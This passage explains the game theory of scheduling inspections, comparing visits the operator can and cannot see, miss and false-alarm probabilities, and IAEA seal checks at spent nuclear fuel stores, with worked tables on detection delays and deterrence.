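| 0.9 | 4.6 months | 9.2 months |

The first visit always falls in the first 5.0 months and the second between 5.0 and 9.4 months. For any number of visits, Avenhaus and Krieger write the solution using a chain of functions h₁, h₂, …, one for each visit. The functions satisfy hₙ′ = hₙ − hₙ₋₁, with h₀ = 0 and h₁(0) = 1, and each later function starts at the value where the previous one ended, hₙ(0) = hₙ₋₁(1). The first three equations contain the same information about speeds as the dial. With k visits, the expected delay is T/hₖ(1).

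The first function is h₁(x) = eˣ, so h₁(1) = e, which gives the T/e found above. The second is h₂(x) = eˣ(e − x), so h₂(1) = e(e − 1) = 4.67. Diamond found that the delay approaches T/(2k + 2/3) as k grows, and the approximation is already good for two visits. The last column below gives the longest delay when the visits are evenly spaced on dates the operator knows.

| Visits (k) | Expected delay, unseen visits | T/(2k + 2/3) | Unseen visits, 12-month period | Known dates, 12-month period |
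|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368T | 0.375T | 4.4 months | 6.0 months |
| 2 | 0.214T | 0.214T | 2.6 months | 4.0 months |
| 3 | 0.150T | 0.150T | 1.8 months | 3.0 months |
| 6 | 0.079T | 0.079T | 0.9 months | 1.7 months |

The probability that the operator starts the violation on the first day equals the delay divided by T, so it falls to 21% with two visits and 15% with three.

With many visits, the expected delay is about half the gap between them. Keller assumed this delay for machines, and the inspector can achieve it against a deliberate opponent by shifting the whole schedule by a secret random amount. Six unseen visits a year are enough to keep the average delay below a month, while eleven evenly spaced visits on known dates are needed to bring the longest delay down to a month.

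This depends on the operator not seeing the visits. In the middle row of the table of dates, an operator who noticed the first visit at 2.6 months could work out that the second would come at 7.8 months. It would then have 5.2 months between inspections, twice the average the schedule is meant to achieve. Evenly spaced visits would have left it four months, which is also the best an inspector with two visits can guarantee against an operator who sees them. Diamond's schedule is therefore risky for an inspector who doubts that its visits are invisible.

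Diamond's solution also assumes that every month of delay is equally harmful. That may be wrong for pollution, because long exposure can do irreversible damage, as Rothenstein and Zamir note. Diamond gave a numerical method for losses that grow faster or slower than the delay, and the best schedule for such losses again needs only one random number.

### When the delay is short enough to deter

So far we have assumed that the operator will cheat. Suppose now that it can also comply. With a gain of 1 for each month a violation goes undetected and a penalty of 4 on detection, it is deterred, as before, only if the expected delay before detection is less than four months. With one unseen visit the expected delay is 4.4 months, so the operator still gains by violating, though only by 0.4 on average. A second visit reduces the delay to 2.6 months, and the operator complies.

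If the penalty is 5, one visit on a random date deters the operator, but one visit on a fixed date does not, because the operator can time a violation to go undetected for at least six months. Above 6, randomness is unnecessary. With a penalty of 7, the inspector can announce any date from the end of month 5 to the end of month 7, and a violation would last at most seven months whether it started on the first day or just after the visit. Avenhaus and Krieger call this result "really surprising", given how elaborate the random schedule is. Secrecy and random dates therefore matter most when the penalty is moderate, because a heavy penalty makes them unnecessary and they cannot prevent cheating with so few visits if the penalty is very light.

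### Visits that miss, and false alarms

Suppose now that each visit has a miss probability β. An operator who waits until the visit has passed gains less by it, because the visit might have missed the violation anyway. The balance becomes q(t)(T − t)(1 − β) = 1. The density is therefore higher than before, the probabilities add up to 1 sooner, and the cut-off moves forward to T(1 − 1/e^(1−β)). The expected delay is

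T/e^(1−β).

For a 12-month period this gives:

| Miss probability (β) | Latest date for a single visit | Expected delay, one visit | Expected delay, two visits (conjectured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 months | 4.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 20% | 6.6 months | 5.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 50% | 4.7 months | 7.3 months | 5.2 months |

An unreliable visit should come earlier. The quality of visits can also matter more than their number, since two visits that each miss half of all violations leave a longer delay than one visit that misses none.

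Mathematicians have proved the formula for one visit with misses, and Diamond proved his solution for any number of visits without them (the first row's 2.6 months is therefore certain). The combination of several visits and misses is still a conjecture. Avenhaus and Krieger adapted the equations for the functions hₙ and report "well-considered and strong evidence" for the result. For two visits the conjectured delay is

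T / [e^(1−β)(e^(1−β) − (1 − β)²)].

A direct calculation confirms half of the conjecture. If the inspector draws the dates from the adapted equations, every start before the cut-off gives the operator exactly the conjectured average delay, and later starts give less. An inspector with two visits and a miss probability of 20% can therefore count on an average delay of at most 3.4 months. Nobody has ruled out that a different arrangement, perhaps with both visits close together, would do better. An inspector who wants a guarantee and does not mind missing a small improvement can already use the conjectured schedule. The formula assumes that the two visits miss violations independently of each other, which may not hold if the same instrument has the same blind spot each time.

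False alarms bring in a different difficulty, because an alarm is something the operator notices. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model of a single visit, a false alarm tells an operator who is still waiting that the visit is over. The operator then starts at once and has the rest of the period to itself. With a false alarm probability α and T = 1, the expected delay is

[α + (1 − β)(1 − α)^((1 − β + α)/α)] / (1 − β + α).

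For β = 20% and α = 5%, the expected delay is 5.43 months in a 12-month period, compared with 5.39 months without false alarms. False alarms add little delay because an inspection is unlikely both to come before the violation and to end in a false alarm. Even with a false alarm probability of 20% and no misses, the delay rises only from 4.4 to 4.6 months. Rothenstein and Zamir also found that the probability that the violation starts on the first day still equals the expected delay as a share of the period, although the simple link between the delay and the cut-off no longer holds.

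Their game is zero-sum, so a false alarm does no harm beyond the information it reveals. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a version in which a false alarm harms both sides and the operator keeps to the date it chose at the start. The probabilities each side uses in choosing its dates then depend on how much a false alarm harms the other. This version has a solution for one visit. For two visits, the method works only if the functions that set the dates are increasing, and nobody has found the conditions under which they are. Avenhaus and Krieger doubt that anyone will find such conditions for three or more visits.

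## Visits the operator can see: spent nuclear fuel stores in Europe

An inspector may be able to test river water without the factory upstream noticing, but has to be let in by the operator to examine spent nuclear fuel. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) uses the fuel store at the Emsland nuclear power plant in Lingen, Germany, as its example. Every visit there is an observable inspection, so the operator knows when the inspectors have just left and can start a violation then.

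### Casks, seals and five minutes

The Lingen store began operating in December 2002. It is a concrete hall about 110 metres long, with walls 1.2 metres thick and room for 130 casks. A loaded cask holds 19 fuel elements. Nobody can check the fuel directly once it is in a cask, so inspectors from the IAEA and from EURATOM, the European Atomic Energy Community, rely on seals on the casks and cameras in the hall.

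Each fuel element contains several kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and one cask holds far more, so the inspector's worst case is a single broken seal among a hundred or so.

Checking a seal takes about five minutes. The metal seals sit on top of casks about six metres high, so the inspector needs a lifting platform to reach them. Fibre-optic seals are at eye level, but in a full hall the inspector may have to squeeze between hot casks to get to them. Radiation is another reason to keep visits short. Paperwork takes up much of the day, leaving two to three hours for seals, enough to check 24 to 36.

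In 2010, inspectors checked the full inventory of each German store once a year and made a routine visit every three months to check a random sample of the seals. The work has grown since then. *Cooperation between Germany, the European Commission and the IAEA*, an abstract for an IAEA symposium, puts the expected stock at more than 1,000 casks, with all spent fuel in casks by the end of 2027. Checking one seal on each of 1,000 casks, at five minutes a seal, takes 83 hours, or about 28 to 42 inspection days at two to three hours a day.

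### From seals to the miss probability

Suppose the operator has broken r of M seals and the inspector checks n seals, chosen at random. One particular broken seal escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/M. If it does, the next escapes with probability 1 − n/(M − 1), because the n checks now fall on the M − 1 other seals, and so on. The miss probability is the product of all r factors:

β = (1 − n/M) × (1 − n/(M − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(M − r + 1)).

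If one seal is broken, the detection probability 1 − β is n/M, the fraction of seals checked. An inspector who checks 36 of 100 seals has a 36% chance of finding the broken one. If three are broken, the chance of finding at least one is 74%.

The formula holds only if the operator cannot guess which seals the inspector will choose, so the inspector has to draw a fresh sample at every visit. If the inspector checked half the casks in spring and the other half in autumn, the operator would know after the spring visit that it could safely break the seals on the first half until the end of the year.

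### One visit between two inventory checks

The reference period T runs from one full inventory check to the next, and the inspector makes one visit at time t. It makes sense for the operator to break a seal only on the first day or just after the visit, because waiting longer in either case shortens the time before detection.

If the operator starts on the first day, the inspector finds the broken seal after a time t with probability 1 − β. Otherwise the violation lasts until the inventory check. The expected delay is (1 − β)t + βT. If the operator waits for the visit, the delay is T − t. A later visit makes the first of these delays longer and the second shorter, so the worse of the two is smallest when they are equal:

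(1 − β)t + βT = T − t.

This gives a visit at t = T(1 − β)/(2 − β) and an expected delay of

T/(2 − β).

With β = 0, the inspector should come in the middle of the year, and the delay is six months. With β = 50%, the inspector should come at the end of month 4, and the delay is eight months. As with unseen visits, an unreliable visit should come earlier.

The operator's best plan is to start on the first day with probability 1/(2 − β) and otherwise to wait for the visit. The inspector then gains nothing by changing the date. If detection is certain (β = 0), the probability of starting on the first day is 1/2.

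### Any number of visits

With k visits, the inspector wants the first day and the moment after each visit to be equally attractive to the operator. Call the common expected delay D. A violation that starts just after one visit lasts at least until the next. There, the inspector misses it with probability β, and the operator is then as well off as if it had started at that moment, with an expected delay of D still to come. So D equals the gap between the visits plus βD, which means that the gap is (1 − β)D. After the last visit only the inventory check remains, so the final gap is D itself. The k shorter gaps and the final one have to fill the period, and therefore

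D = T / (1 + k(1 − β)).

Avenhaus and Krieger prove that no other plan guarantees the inspector a shorter average delay. Each visit counts as a fraction 1 − β of a full inventory check. With three visits in a 12-month period, the schedule is:

| Miss probability (β) | Visits at the end of month | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0, 6.0 and 9.0 | 3.0 months |
| 20% | 2.8, 5.6 and 8.5 | 3.5 months |
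| 50% | 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 | 4.8 months |

Common sense would have suggested the first row. Avenhaus and Krieger doubt that anyone would arrive at the others without a calculation.

A short argument also shows that equal spacing is optimal for perfect visits. The visits divide the year into k + 1 stretches, whose lengths add up to T. The operator can pick one of these stretches at random, with equal probability, and start at its beginning. It does not need to know the dates in advance, because it can count the visits as they happen. Its average delay is then the average length of a stretch, T/(k + 1), whatever dates the inspector chose. No schedule, fixed or random, can therefore guarantee a shorter average delay, and equal spacing limits the delay to exactly this length.

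The inspector can therefore publish the dates, and choosing them at random has no advantage in this model. Avenhaus and Krieger report that practitioners sometimes resist this conclusion because they feel that keeping the adversary guessing must help. Random dates do no harm if there is only one visit and its average date is right.

When the inspector draws the dates of two visits at random, keeping the same average dates is not enough to avoid a loss, although Avenhaus and Krieger write that it is. Suppose the first visit comes at the end of month 2 or month 6, with equal probability, and the second always comes at the end of month 8. The dates then have the required averages, months 4 and 8. If the first visit comes in month 2, an operator who has waited for it can start at once and has six months before detection. If it comes in month 6, the operator can start after the second visit instead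 and has four months. The average is five months instead of four. To prevent this, the inspector has to make the second date depend on the first, so that on average it falls halfway between the first visit and the end of the year.

The inspector also gains nothing by choosing each date only after the previous visit. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) shows that the best dates and the expected delay are the same as when the inspector fixes all the dates in advance.

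### What secrecy is worth

Diamond's schedule for unseen inspections gives shorter delays with the same number of visits. For perfect visits in a 12-month period, the comparison is:

| Visits | Operator sees them | Operator does not see them | Seen visits needed to do at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 4.4 months | 2 |
| 2 | 4.0 months | 2.6 months | 4 |
| 3 | 3.0 months | 1.8 months | 6 |

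One visit the operator cannot see is about as effective as two visible ones. The advantage shrinks when visits can miss violations. If a single visit misses half of all violations, hiding it shortens the delay only from 8.0 to 7.3 months, while a visible visit that misses none would shorten it to 6.0 months.

Limiting visits to a few possible dates also reduces the advantage of hiding them. If visits can take place only at the end of a quarter, one perfect visit leaves a delay of 5.5 months when the operator cannot react to the visit and 6 months when it can. With two perfect visits on the three possible dates, the delay is four months in both cases. Inspectors would therefore gain little or nothing by hiding their visits at stores with quarterly visits.

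Secrecy in this sense means that the operator never learns of the visit. The operator at Lingen can see a surprise visit as soon as the inspectors arrive, so in the model it achieves no more than an announced one. This matters because surprise has practical drawbacks. Avenhaus and Krieger cite a 2001 paper in which Sanborn weighed the intuitive appeal of random inspections against the difficulty of carrying them out and the burden on the operator.

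The argument against surprise holds only if the evidence is still there when the inspectors arrive. If a few days' warning gave the operator time to hide a violation, an unannounced visit would find more than an announced one. The 2010 report leaves out this possibility because including it would require assumptions about what an operator can conceal within the notice period. The omission seems harmless for a seal that nobody can repair or copy, but it would matter for an activity that the operator can stop and clear away overnight.

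### Many light visits or a few thorough ones

If the operator needs to break only one seal, the detection probability is n/M, and k(1 − β) becomes kn/M. The expected delay then depends only on the total number of seal checks in a year. With 100 casks, 100 checks give an expected delay of six months whether the inspector makes them in one visit or over five visits of 20, as long as the dates follow the formula. Since each visit also requires travel and paperwork, the inspector should make as few visits as possible.

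Avenhaus and Krieger reach the same conclusion in a slightly different game, in which visits can take place only at the end of a quarter and the operator fixes its plan in advance. They ask for an expected delay of six months in a store with 100 casks and one broken seal. Write a for the overhead cost of a visit and b for the cost of checking one seal. (This b is a price and has nothing to do with the penalty b in the deterrence rule.)

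| Visits | Largest acceptable β | Seals per visit | Seals in total | Time per visit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 84 | 84 | 7 h | a + 84b |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 100 | 4 h 10 min | 2a + 100b |
| 3 | 54.4% | 46 | 138 | 3 h 50 min | 3a + 138b |

One visit is cheapest for any values of a and b, because it saves both trips and seals. If the operator can react to visits, a single visit has to cover all 100 seals instead of 84. The totals for two and three visits stay at 100 and 138, so one visit is still the best choice. The total for three visits is high because of the quarterly dates. Visits with such a high miss probability are better held at the end of months 2, 4 and 6, where 102 checks would be enough.

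Avenhaus and Krieger add that overnight stays might favour more visits, since nobody can check 84 seals in a day, but their own figures don't support this. At 36 seals a day, one visit takes three days, two visits take four days in all, and three visits take six.

Their other example has a different answer. Visits can now take place at any time, the operator can react to them, and it has to break three of the 100 seals to get enough material. The inspector wants an expected delay of 2.9 months. Three visits are too few, even if they never miss anything, because they leave a delay of three months. With more visits, the requirement is:

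| Visits | Largest acceptable β | Seals per visit | Seals in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.6% | 40 | 160 | 4a + 160b |
| 5 | 37.2% | 28 | 140 | 5a + 140b |
| 6 | 47.7% | 22 | 132 | 6a + 132b |
| 7 | 55.2% | 18 | 126 | 7a + 126b |

With three broken seals, the total now falls as the number of visits rises, because the first checks in a visit add more to the chance of detection than the later ones. A sample of 20 has a 49% chance of including at least one broken seal, and doubling the sample to 40 raises that chance only to 79%, so it is better to spread the checks over more visits.

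Going from four visits to five saves 20 checks, so it is worthwhile if a is less than 20b. A sixth visit saves only eight more, so it is worthwhile if a is less than 8b. Of these options, five visits are cheapest when a is between 8b and 20b, four when a is higher, six when a is between 6b and 8b, and seven when a is less than 6b.

If b is only the cost of five minutes of an inspector's time, 20b is the cost of 100 minutes, and a trip to the store surely costs more than that, which points to four visits. But with four visits, the inspector has to check 40 seals each time, which takes three hours and 20 minutes, more than fits into one day. With five visits, 28 seals take two hours and 20 minutes. If the agency pays mainly by the day, five one-day visits are cheaper than four two-day visits. If only two hours a day are available for seals, the best choice is six visits of 22 seals. The length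 of the working day in the hall may therefore matter more than the price of a seal.

### How many visits deter a violation

As before, b is the penalty, d is the gain per unit of time, and the operator complies if the expected delay D is shorter than b/d, because dD − b is then negative. This ratio is how long a violation has to last for the gain to equal the penalty. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a journal article with the same main title as their report, warn that d depends on the unit of time. A gain of 12 a year is a gain of 1 a month, so mixing the two units makes the result wrong by a factor of twelve.

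Putting the formula for visible visits into this rule gives the number of visits an inspector needs:

k(1 − β) > dT/b − 1.

For a single broken seal, the left side is the total number of checks divided by M. Suppose a store has 100 casks, the period is 12 months and the gain is 1 a month. If the penalty is 8, more than 50 checks a year deter the operator, and the inspector can make them in one visit. If the penalty is 5, the inspector needs more than 140 checks, for example two visits of 71 seals each. If it is 2, the inspector needs more than 500, or at least six visits of 84 seals each. If the penalty is above 12, the yearly inventory check is enough to deter the operator.

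Avenhaus and Krieger use these thresholds to define "effective" and "efficient", two terms safeguards officials use to describe their system. Inspections are effective if they make compliance the operator's best choice, and efficient if they do so with the least work. In the example with a penalty of 8, checking all 100 seals in the middle of the year would be effective but inefficient, because it would take about twice as much work as necessary.

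When the inspector has more visits than it needs, it has some freedom over the dates. Suppose the penalty is 5 and the inspector makes two visits that never miss anything. Equal spacing would put them at the end of months 4 and 8 and leave a delay of four months. But any schedule without a gap of more than five months deters the operator, so the first visit can take place between months 2 and 5 and the second between months 7 and 10, as long as they are no more than five months apart. Kilgour (1992) called such a set of schedules a "cone of deterrence". The equally spaced schedule lies inside it.

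False alarms change little here. The 2011 article covers two visible visits that may raise false alarms, each of which costs the operator an amount f. The delay that b/d has to exceed rises from T/(3 − 2β) to

T/(3 − 2β) + α(f/d)(3 − β)/(3 − 2β).

With β = 20%, α = 5% and a false alarm that harms the operator as much as one month of violation would benefit it, the threshold rises from 4.62 to 4.67 months, or by less than two days. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that inspectors can ignore false alarms when planning inspection dates. This is reasonable for seals, where the inspector can usually clear up a mistake on the spot. It would be less reasonable if false alarms were common and harmful. With α = 20% and harm equal to four months' gain, the threshold would rise by almost a month.

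### How the agencies choose

Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that the IAEA does not set the frequency of its visits this way. Governments agree on frequencies and procedures, and the budget follows from that. The IAEA also keeps the miss probability fixed instead of accepting a higher one when it makes more visits. The formula is still useful for working out what delay the agreed number of visits can achieve.

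For German stores, the IAEA proposed in 2010 to keep the yearly inventory check but replace its quarterly visits with a single random one. Each store would have a 20% chance of being selected for this visit and would get 24 hours' notice. EURATOM planned one interim visit a year of its own. An operator who broke a seal on the first day would have an 80% chance of seeing no IAEA visit before the inventory check. If the IAEA relied only on its own seal checks, the expected delay before detection would be at least 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 months, compared with three months for quarterly visits that always detect a broken seal. The proposal relied on surveillance records to cover the 24 hours between the notice and the inspectors' arrival.

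At the Temelín nuclear power plant in the Czech Republic, inspectors check the seals once a year and IAEA cameras monitor the casks continuously, according to ČEZ's *International Inspectors Check Spent Nuclear Fuel Relocation at Temelín*. With no interim visits, the formula gives a delay of 12 months, so any earlier detection depends on the cameras.

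## Detection before a deadline: nuclear conversion times

Whether three months or twelve is too long for a broken seal to go unnoticed depends on what someone could do with the fuel in the meantime. The IAEA's model agreement of 1972, which Avenhaus and Krieger quote, asks for "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of its declared peaceful use. To decide what is timely, the agency estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives these figures:

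| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxide, other compounds or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested its conversion plant and made the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to move the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon. Both choices shorten the conversion times, which makes them cautious estimates for an inspector to use.

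Under the IAEA rule quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. It may be longer in a state where the agency has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. For spent fuel, Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, give a goal of three months, the upper end of the range in the table. The IAEA now plans its inspections state by state in internal documents, which can set targets such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain time. Such a target applies to material that disappears all at once, while the material balance is used to detect slow theft in small amounts.

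### Late detection counts for nothing

Suppose the deadline for spent fuel is three months and an inspector can afford two visits a year on average. The visits never miss a violation, but the operator can see them. (To keep the example simple, there is no yearly inventory check.)

If the inspector comes every six months, the operator can start a violation just after a visit, and it always lasts six months. Alternatively, the inspector can toss a coin at the end of every quarter and visit only if it lands heads. A violation that starts just after a quarter-end then lasts three months with probability 1/2, six months with probability 1/4, nine months with probability 1/8, and so on, which again averages six months.

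The two plans have the same average delay, but the first never meets the deadline if the operator times the violation well, while the second meets it half the time. Inspecting every four months would cost more and shorten the longest delay to four months, which is still a month past the deadline.

### The share of periods an inspector can cover

Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, built a game around such a deadline, or critical time. The reference period consists of L shorter periods, each as long as the critical time. The inspector makes k < L visits, each at the end of one of these shorter periods. The operator either complies throughout or starts one violation at the beginning of any shorter period. To catch a violation in time, the inspector has to visit at the end of the shorter period in which it started and not overlook the violation. Both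 sides fix their plans at the start.

The inspector's best plan is to give every period the same probability of a visit, k/L. The probability of timely detection is then

(k/L)(1 − β),

and no other plan can guarantee more. The visit probabilities of the L periods always add up to k, so if one is above k/L, another must be below it, and the operator can choose that one. The operator, for its part, can pick a period at random, with equal odds. Whichever k periods the inspector has chosen, the operator's period is then among them with probability k/L.

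The operator would not benefit from being allowed to start in the middle of a period, because the time from the start of the violation to its deadline would still include exactly one possible visit, unless the year ended first.

The inspector can draw the dates in more than one way. With 12 monthly periods and four visits, it could choose at random among all 495 possible sets of dates. It could also choose at random among just three timetables, starting in January, February and March, each with a visit every three months. Either way, each month has a one-in-three chance of a visit. Avenhaus and Krieger suggest choosing whichever plan fits the inspector's practice best, for example the one with the fewest timetables. That is sensible only if the operator cannot react during the year, because with three timetables the first visit reveals the dates of the rest.

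Suppose the operator gains d if it is not caught in time and loses b if it is. The threshold from the one-shot game then applies to timely detection, and the inspector needs

k ≥ L × d / [(b + d)(1 − β)].

For a gain of 1 and a miss probability of 20%, the smallest sufficient number of visits a year is:

| Critical time | Periods in a year | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
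| 1 week | 52 | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| 1 month | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Deterrence depends on the share of periods inspected, so plutonium metal needs many times more visits than spent fuel. A severe penalty removes much of the need for these extra visits.

Avenhaus and Krieger apply the formula to a museum with night watchmen. A shift lasts 12 hours and a theft takes a quarter of an hour, so the shift has 48 periods. If the penalty is three times the gain and a watchman never misses a thief, 12 rounds a night are enough, or one an hour on average. They doubt that anyone has justified a watchman's rounds in this way.

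In the model, the operator faces no penalty if detection comes late. This is too pessimistic if other governments would still punish a state that already had its bomb. A penalty for late detection would reduce d, so fewer visits would be enough.

A more serious problem arises if the operator can see the visits. With two periods, one perfect visit, a gain of 1 and a penalty of 3, an unseen visit detects half of all violations in time, well above the 25% needed to deter the operator. If the operator can see the visit, this is Dresher's game again, and the operator gains 0.2 on average. A heavier penalty reduces this average gain but never eliminates it.

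### False alarms

False alarms rarely matter when inspectors check seals, but they do when inspectors measure loose material, such as uranium powder at a fuel factory.

Without false alarms, both players' payoffs depend only on the probability of timely detection, which the inspector wants to raise and the operator wants to lower. False alarms harm both players, so a game that includes them is not zero-sum, even if the operator is certain to violate.

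False alarms also change the best dates. In the solution by Canty and colleagues, only inspections before the violation can lead to costly false alarms. An operator who waits one more period before violating may therefore suffer another false alarm first. This makes late violations less attractive, so the inspector can guard against them less. If f is the operator's loss from a false alarm, the operator is indifferent between the periods when each has x times the visit probability of the one before, where

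x = 1 − fα / [(b + d)(1 − β)].

The middle row of the table has monthly periods and a penalty of 3. If a false alarm has a probability of 10% and the operator loses 0.8 when one occurs, x is 0.975. With four visits, the probability of a visit then falls from 38% in the first month to 29% in the last, instead of staying at 33%.

Four visits no longer deter this operator. It loses an average of 0.32 to false alarms if it complies but only 0.22 if it violates, so it prefers to violate, even though either choice leaves it worse off than no inspections would. With a fifth visit, it loses an average of 0.53 by violating and 0.40 by complying, so it prefers to comply.

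More visits do not always help, however. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, b and d are both 19, a false alarm reduces the operator's payoff by 1, α is 25% and β is about 6%. With 50 periods, 33 visits deter the operator, compared with 27 if there were no false alarms. With 120 periods, no number of visits deters the operator. With 82 or more visits, the inspector is certain to come at the first opportunity, but the operator still violates in the first period. The inspector will almost certainly catch the violation, but detection ends the game and spares the operator a long series of false alarms.

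This strange result depends on the assumption that false alarms stop after a violation. If they continue, all periods again get the same visit probability, and 65 visits are enough in the example with 120 periods and four in the monthly one. Avenhaus and Krieger think the first assumption is usually more realistic, because the inspector either catches the violation in time or "somehow" finds out that it has lost. This seems doubtful for a secret diversion, since an inspector who suspects nothing would keep visiting.

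The inspector can also choose α and announce it, as in the one-shot game. Avenhaus and Krieger work this out for two periods and one visit, with a penalty of 10 and a loss of 3 from a false alarm. A diversion shifts the measurement by 1.5 standard deviations. The inspector announces the lowest α that deters the operator. If the measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, the results are:

| Gain if not caught in time | False alarm probability | Miss probability |
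|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 39% |
| 6 | 30% | 17% |
| 12 | No value deters | – |

In the last row, a better instrument would not help either, because the threshold is 12/22, or 55%, and one visit in two periods detects at most half of all violations in time. In the middle row, deterrence breaks down again if α rises above about 91%, because honest operators then face an alarm almost as often as cheats do.

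(These models treat false alarms as accidents. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that the burglars in the film *How to Steal a Million* cause them on purpose.)

### When to draw the dates at random

In a 1992 study in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*, Sanborn compared the average delay and the probability of timely detection under random and periodic schedules. Sanborn and Lu later summarised the study.

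He found that simple periodic visits kept the average delay at least as short as a wide class of random schedules did. This is because, as at the spent fuel stores, random dates do not reduce the average gap between visits.

A year earlier, Canty and Avenhaus had reached the opposite conclusion for the same kind of site, a spent fuel pool. Their inspector picked four of 12 monthly dates at random, and the average delay was shorter than with periodic visits. Sanborn and Lu attribute the disagreement to when the operator chooses its date. Canty and Avenhaus's 1991 model makes it choose before the year begins, whereas Sanborn let it decide as the year went on. Diamond's gain from random dates also depends on the operator choosing in advance, because an operator who never sees a visit learns nothing that would make it worth changing its plan.

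The 1991 assumption may sometimes hold even for visible visits. Avenhaus and Krieger defend it by arguing that a state needs time to prepare a diversion and to get the equipment for a bomb. But a state that has finished its preparations could wait a few weeks for the inspectors to leave, so Sanborn's assumption seems safer.

For timely detection, an inspector that has enough visits for every critical period should inspect once in each, on fixed dates, because random dates would create gaps longer than the deadline. If it has fewer visits, Sanborn's rule is to keep the same fixed dates, one critical time apart, and inspect on each with the same fixed probability, as in the earlier example of a coin toss at the end of every quarter. Even if the operator knows the dates, the odds and every past visit, it cannot find a period with a lower chance of inspection.

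The probability of timely detection depends on how far apart the inspection opportunities are. Suppose the inspector makes an average of two visits a year, the deadline is three months, and visits never miss a violation. With quarterly opportunities, each used with probability 1/2, the probability of timely detection is 50%. With monthly opportunities, each used with probability 1/6, it is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%. If a visit is equally likely on any day, it is about 39%. Closer opportunities lower the probability because two visits sometimes fall within the same three months, and the second adds nothing.

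| Inspector's aim | Operator can react to visits | Operator cannot react |
|---|---|---|
| Short average delay | Evenly spaced dates | Random dates |
| Meet a deadline, enough visits for every period | A visit every period | A visit every period |
| Meet a deadline, too few visits | Each opportunity used with the same probability, drawn separately | Any draw that gives each period the same probability |

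With separate draws, such as the coin toss that von Stengel suggested for a test ban, the visits never run out but the workload is uncertain. With four coin tosses a year, a site gets no visits in one year out of 16, and four visits equally often. This uncertainty would matter little to an agency with 100 such sites, because its total would usually stay within about 20 of the expected 200 visits.

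Random visits can also save travel. Suppose the target is a 40% probability of timely detection in a store with 100 seals, one of them broken. The inspector can check 40 seals every quarter, or toss a coin each quarter and check 80 if it lands heads. Both plans need 160 checks a year on average, but the coin-toss plan averages two trips a year instead of four. If three seals are broken, the quarterly plan needs 64 checks a year and the coin-toss plan averages 84, so the coin-toss plan is better only if saving two trips matters more than avoiding 20 extra checks.

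Lu and Teichmann's *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* proposed a method of this kind, with fewer but more thorough visits. Lu's *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time* went further and let inspections begin at any moment while still meeting set goals for timeliness and detection probability. This is an advantage when the evidence does not last. Inspections at fixed times are adequate for detecting a missing fuel element, but an operator who can remove the evidence before the end of the quarter can avoid detection.

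### Short-notice inspections in practice

The first formal agreement on random inspections covered centrifuge enrichment plants. Such a plant makes fuel for power reactors, but its operator could rearrange the centrifuges to produce uranium for weapons. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which negotiated the inspection rules in the early 1980s, settled on unannounced visits to the centrifuge hall. Sanborn and Lu report an average of four to 12 visits a year. The number depends partly on how long the rearrangement and production would take, which is the same reasoning as in the deadline game.

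Fuel factories pose a different problem because the material keeps moving. An inspector who comes a week late may find that a fuel element has already left for a reactor. The solution was a "mailbox" system, in which the operator declares the contents of each item before knowing whether an inspector will come and cannot change the declaration afterwards. The operator also keeps the item on site for an agreed residence time, which works like a critical time.

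The IAEA tried short-notice inspections at a General Electric factory in the United States in 1989 and 1990, with two hours' warning. The inspections did not cover all the material going in and out, apparently in part because there was no mailbox for the operator's declarations. At a Westinghouse factory in 1993, the operator sent its declarations by fax and to a tamper-indicating computer on site. Inspectors visited on eight random dates in about six months. The trial was largely successful, though a small share of the items moved on before inspectors could check them.

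In a trial in 1995 and 1996, the Swedish factory ABB Atom let inspectors into its production area within 30 minutes. The operator liked the method, and the final report called it cost-effective. Surprise solved the problem of timing, but the report also said that the inspectors lacked the resources for an adequate chance of finding defects, so β, the probability of missing them, was still too high.

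During the 1990s, the IAEA concluded that it already had the legal right to inspect important points in declared facilities without notice. Its 2010 proposal for German spent fuel stores was much less demanding than the old three-month goal. If the 20% chance of a random visit is spread evenly over the first three quarter-ends, the IAEA's own seal checks have at most a 7% chance of finding a broken seal within three months, even if every visit would catch any broken seal.

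Advisers who met at the IAEA in 1991 supported random inspections in principle but worried about keeping the plans secret and about the effect on inspectors' morale. They also asked how the agency should report on a facility that had not been selected for inspection. In the deadline game, such a facility had the same chance of inspection as all the others, and that chance deters its operator. But if a violation has already taken place there, the agency has no evidence of it.

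## What happens under real schedules: pollution checks and laboratory games

Inspectors have caught very few states diverting nuclear material, and nobody knows how many they missed, so nuclear safeguards provide little evidence of how operators respond to an inspection schedule. Air pollution provides more evidence, because satellites can measure it on days when nobody on the ground does.

### One monitored day in six

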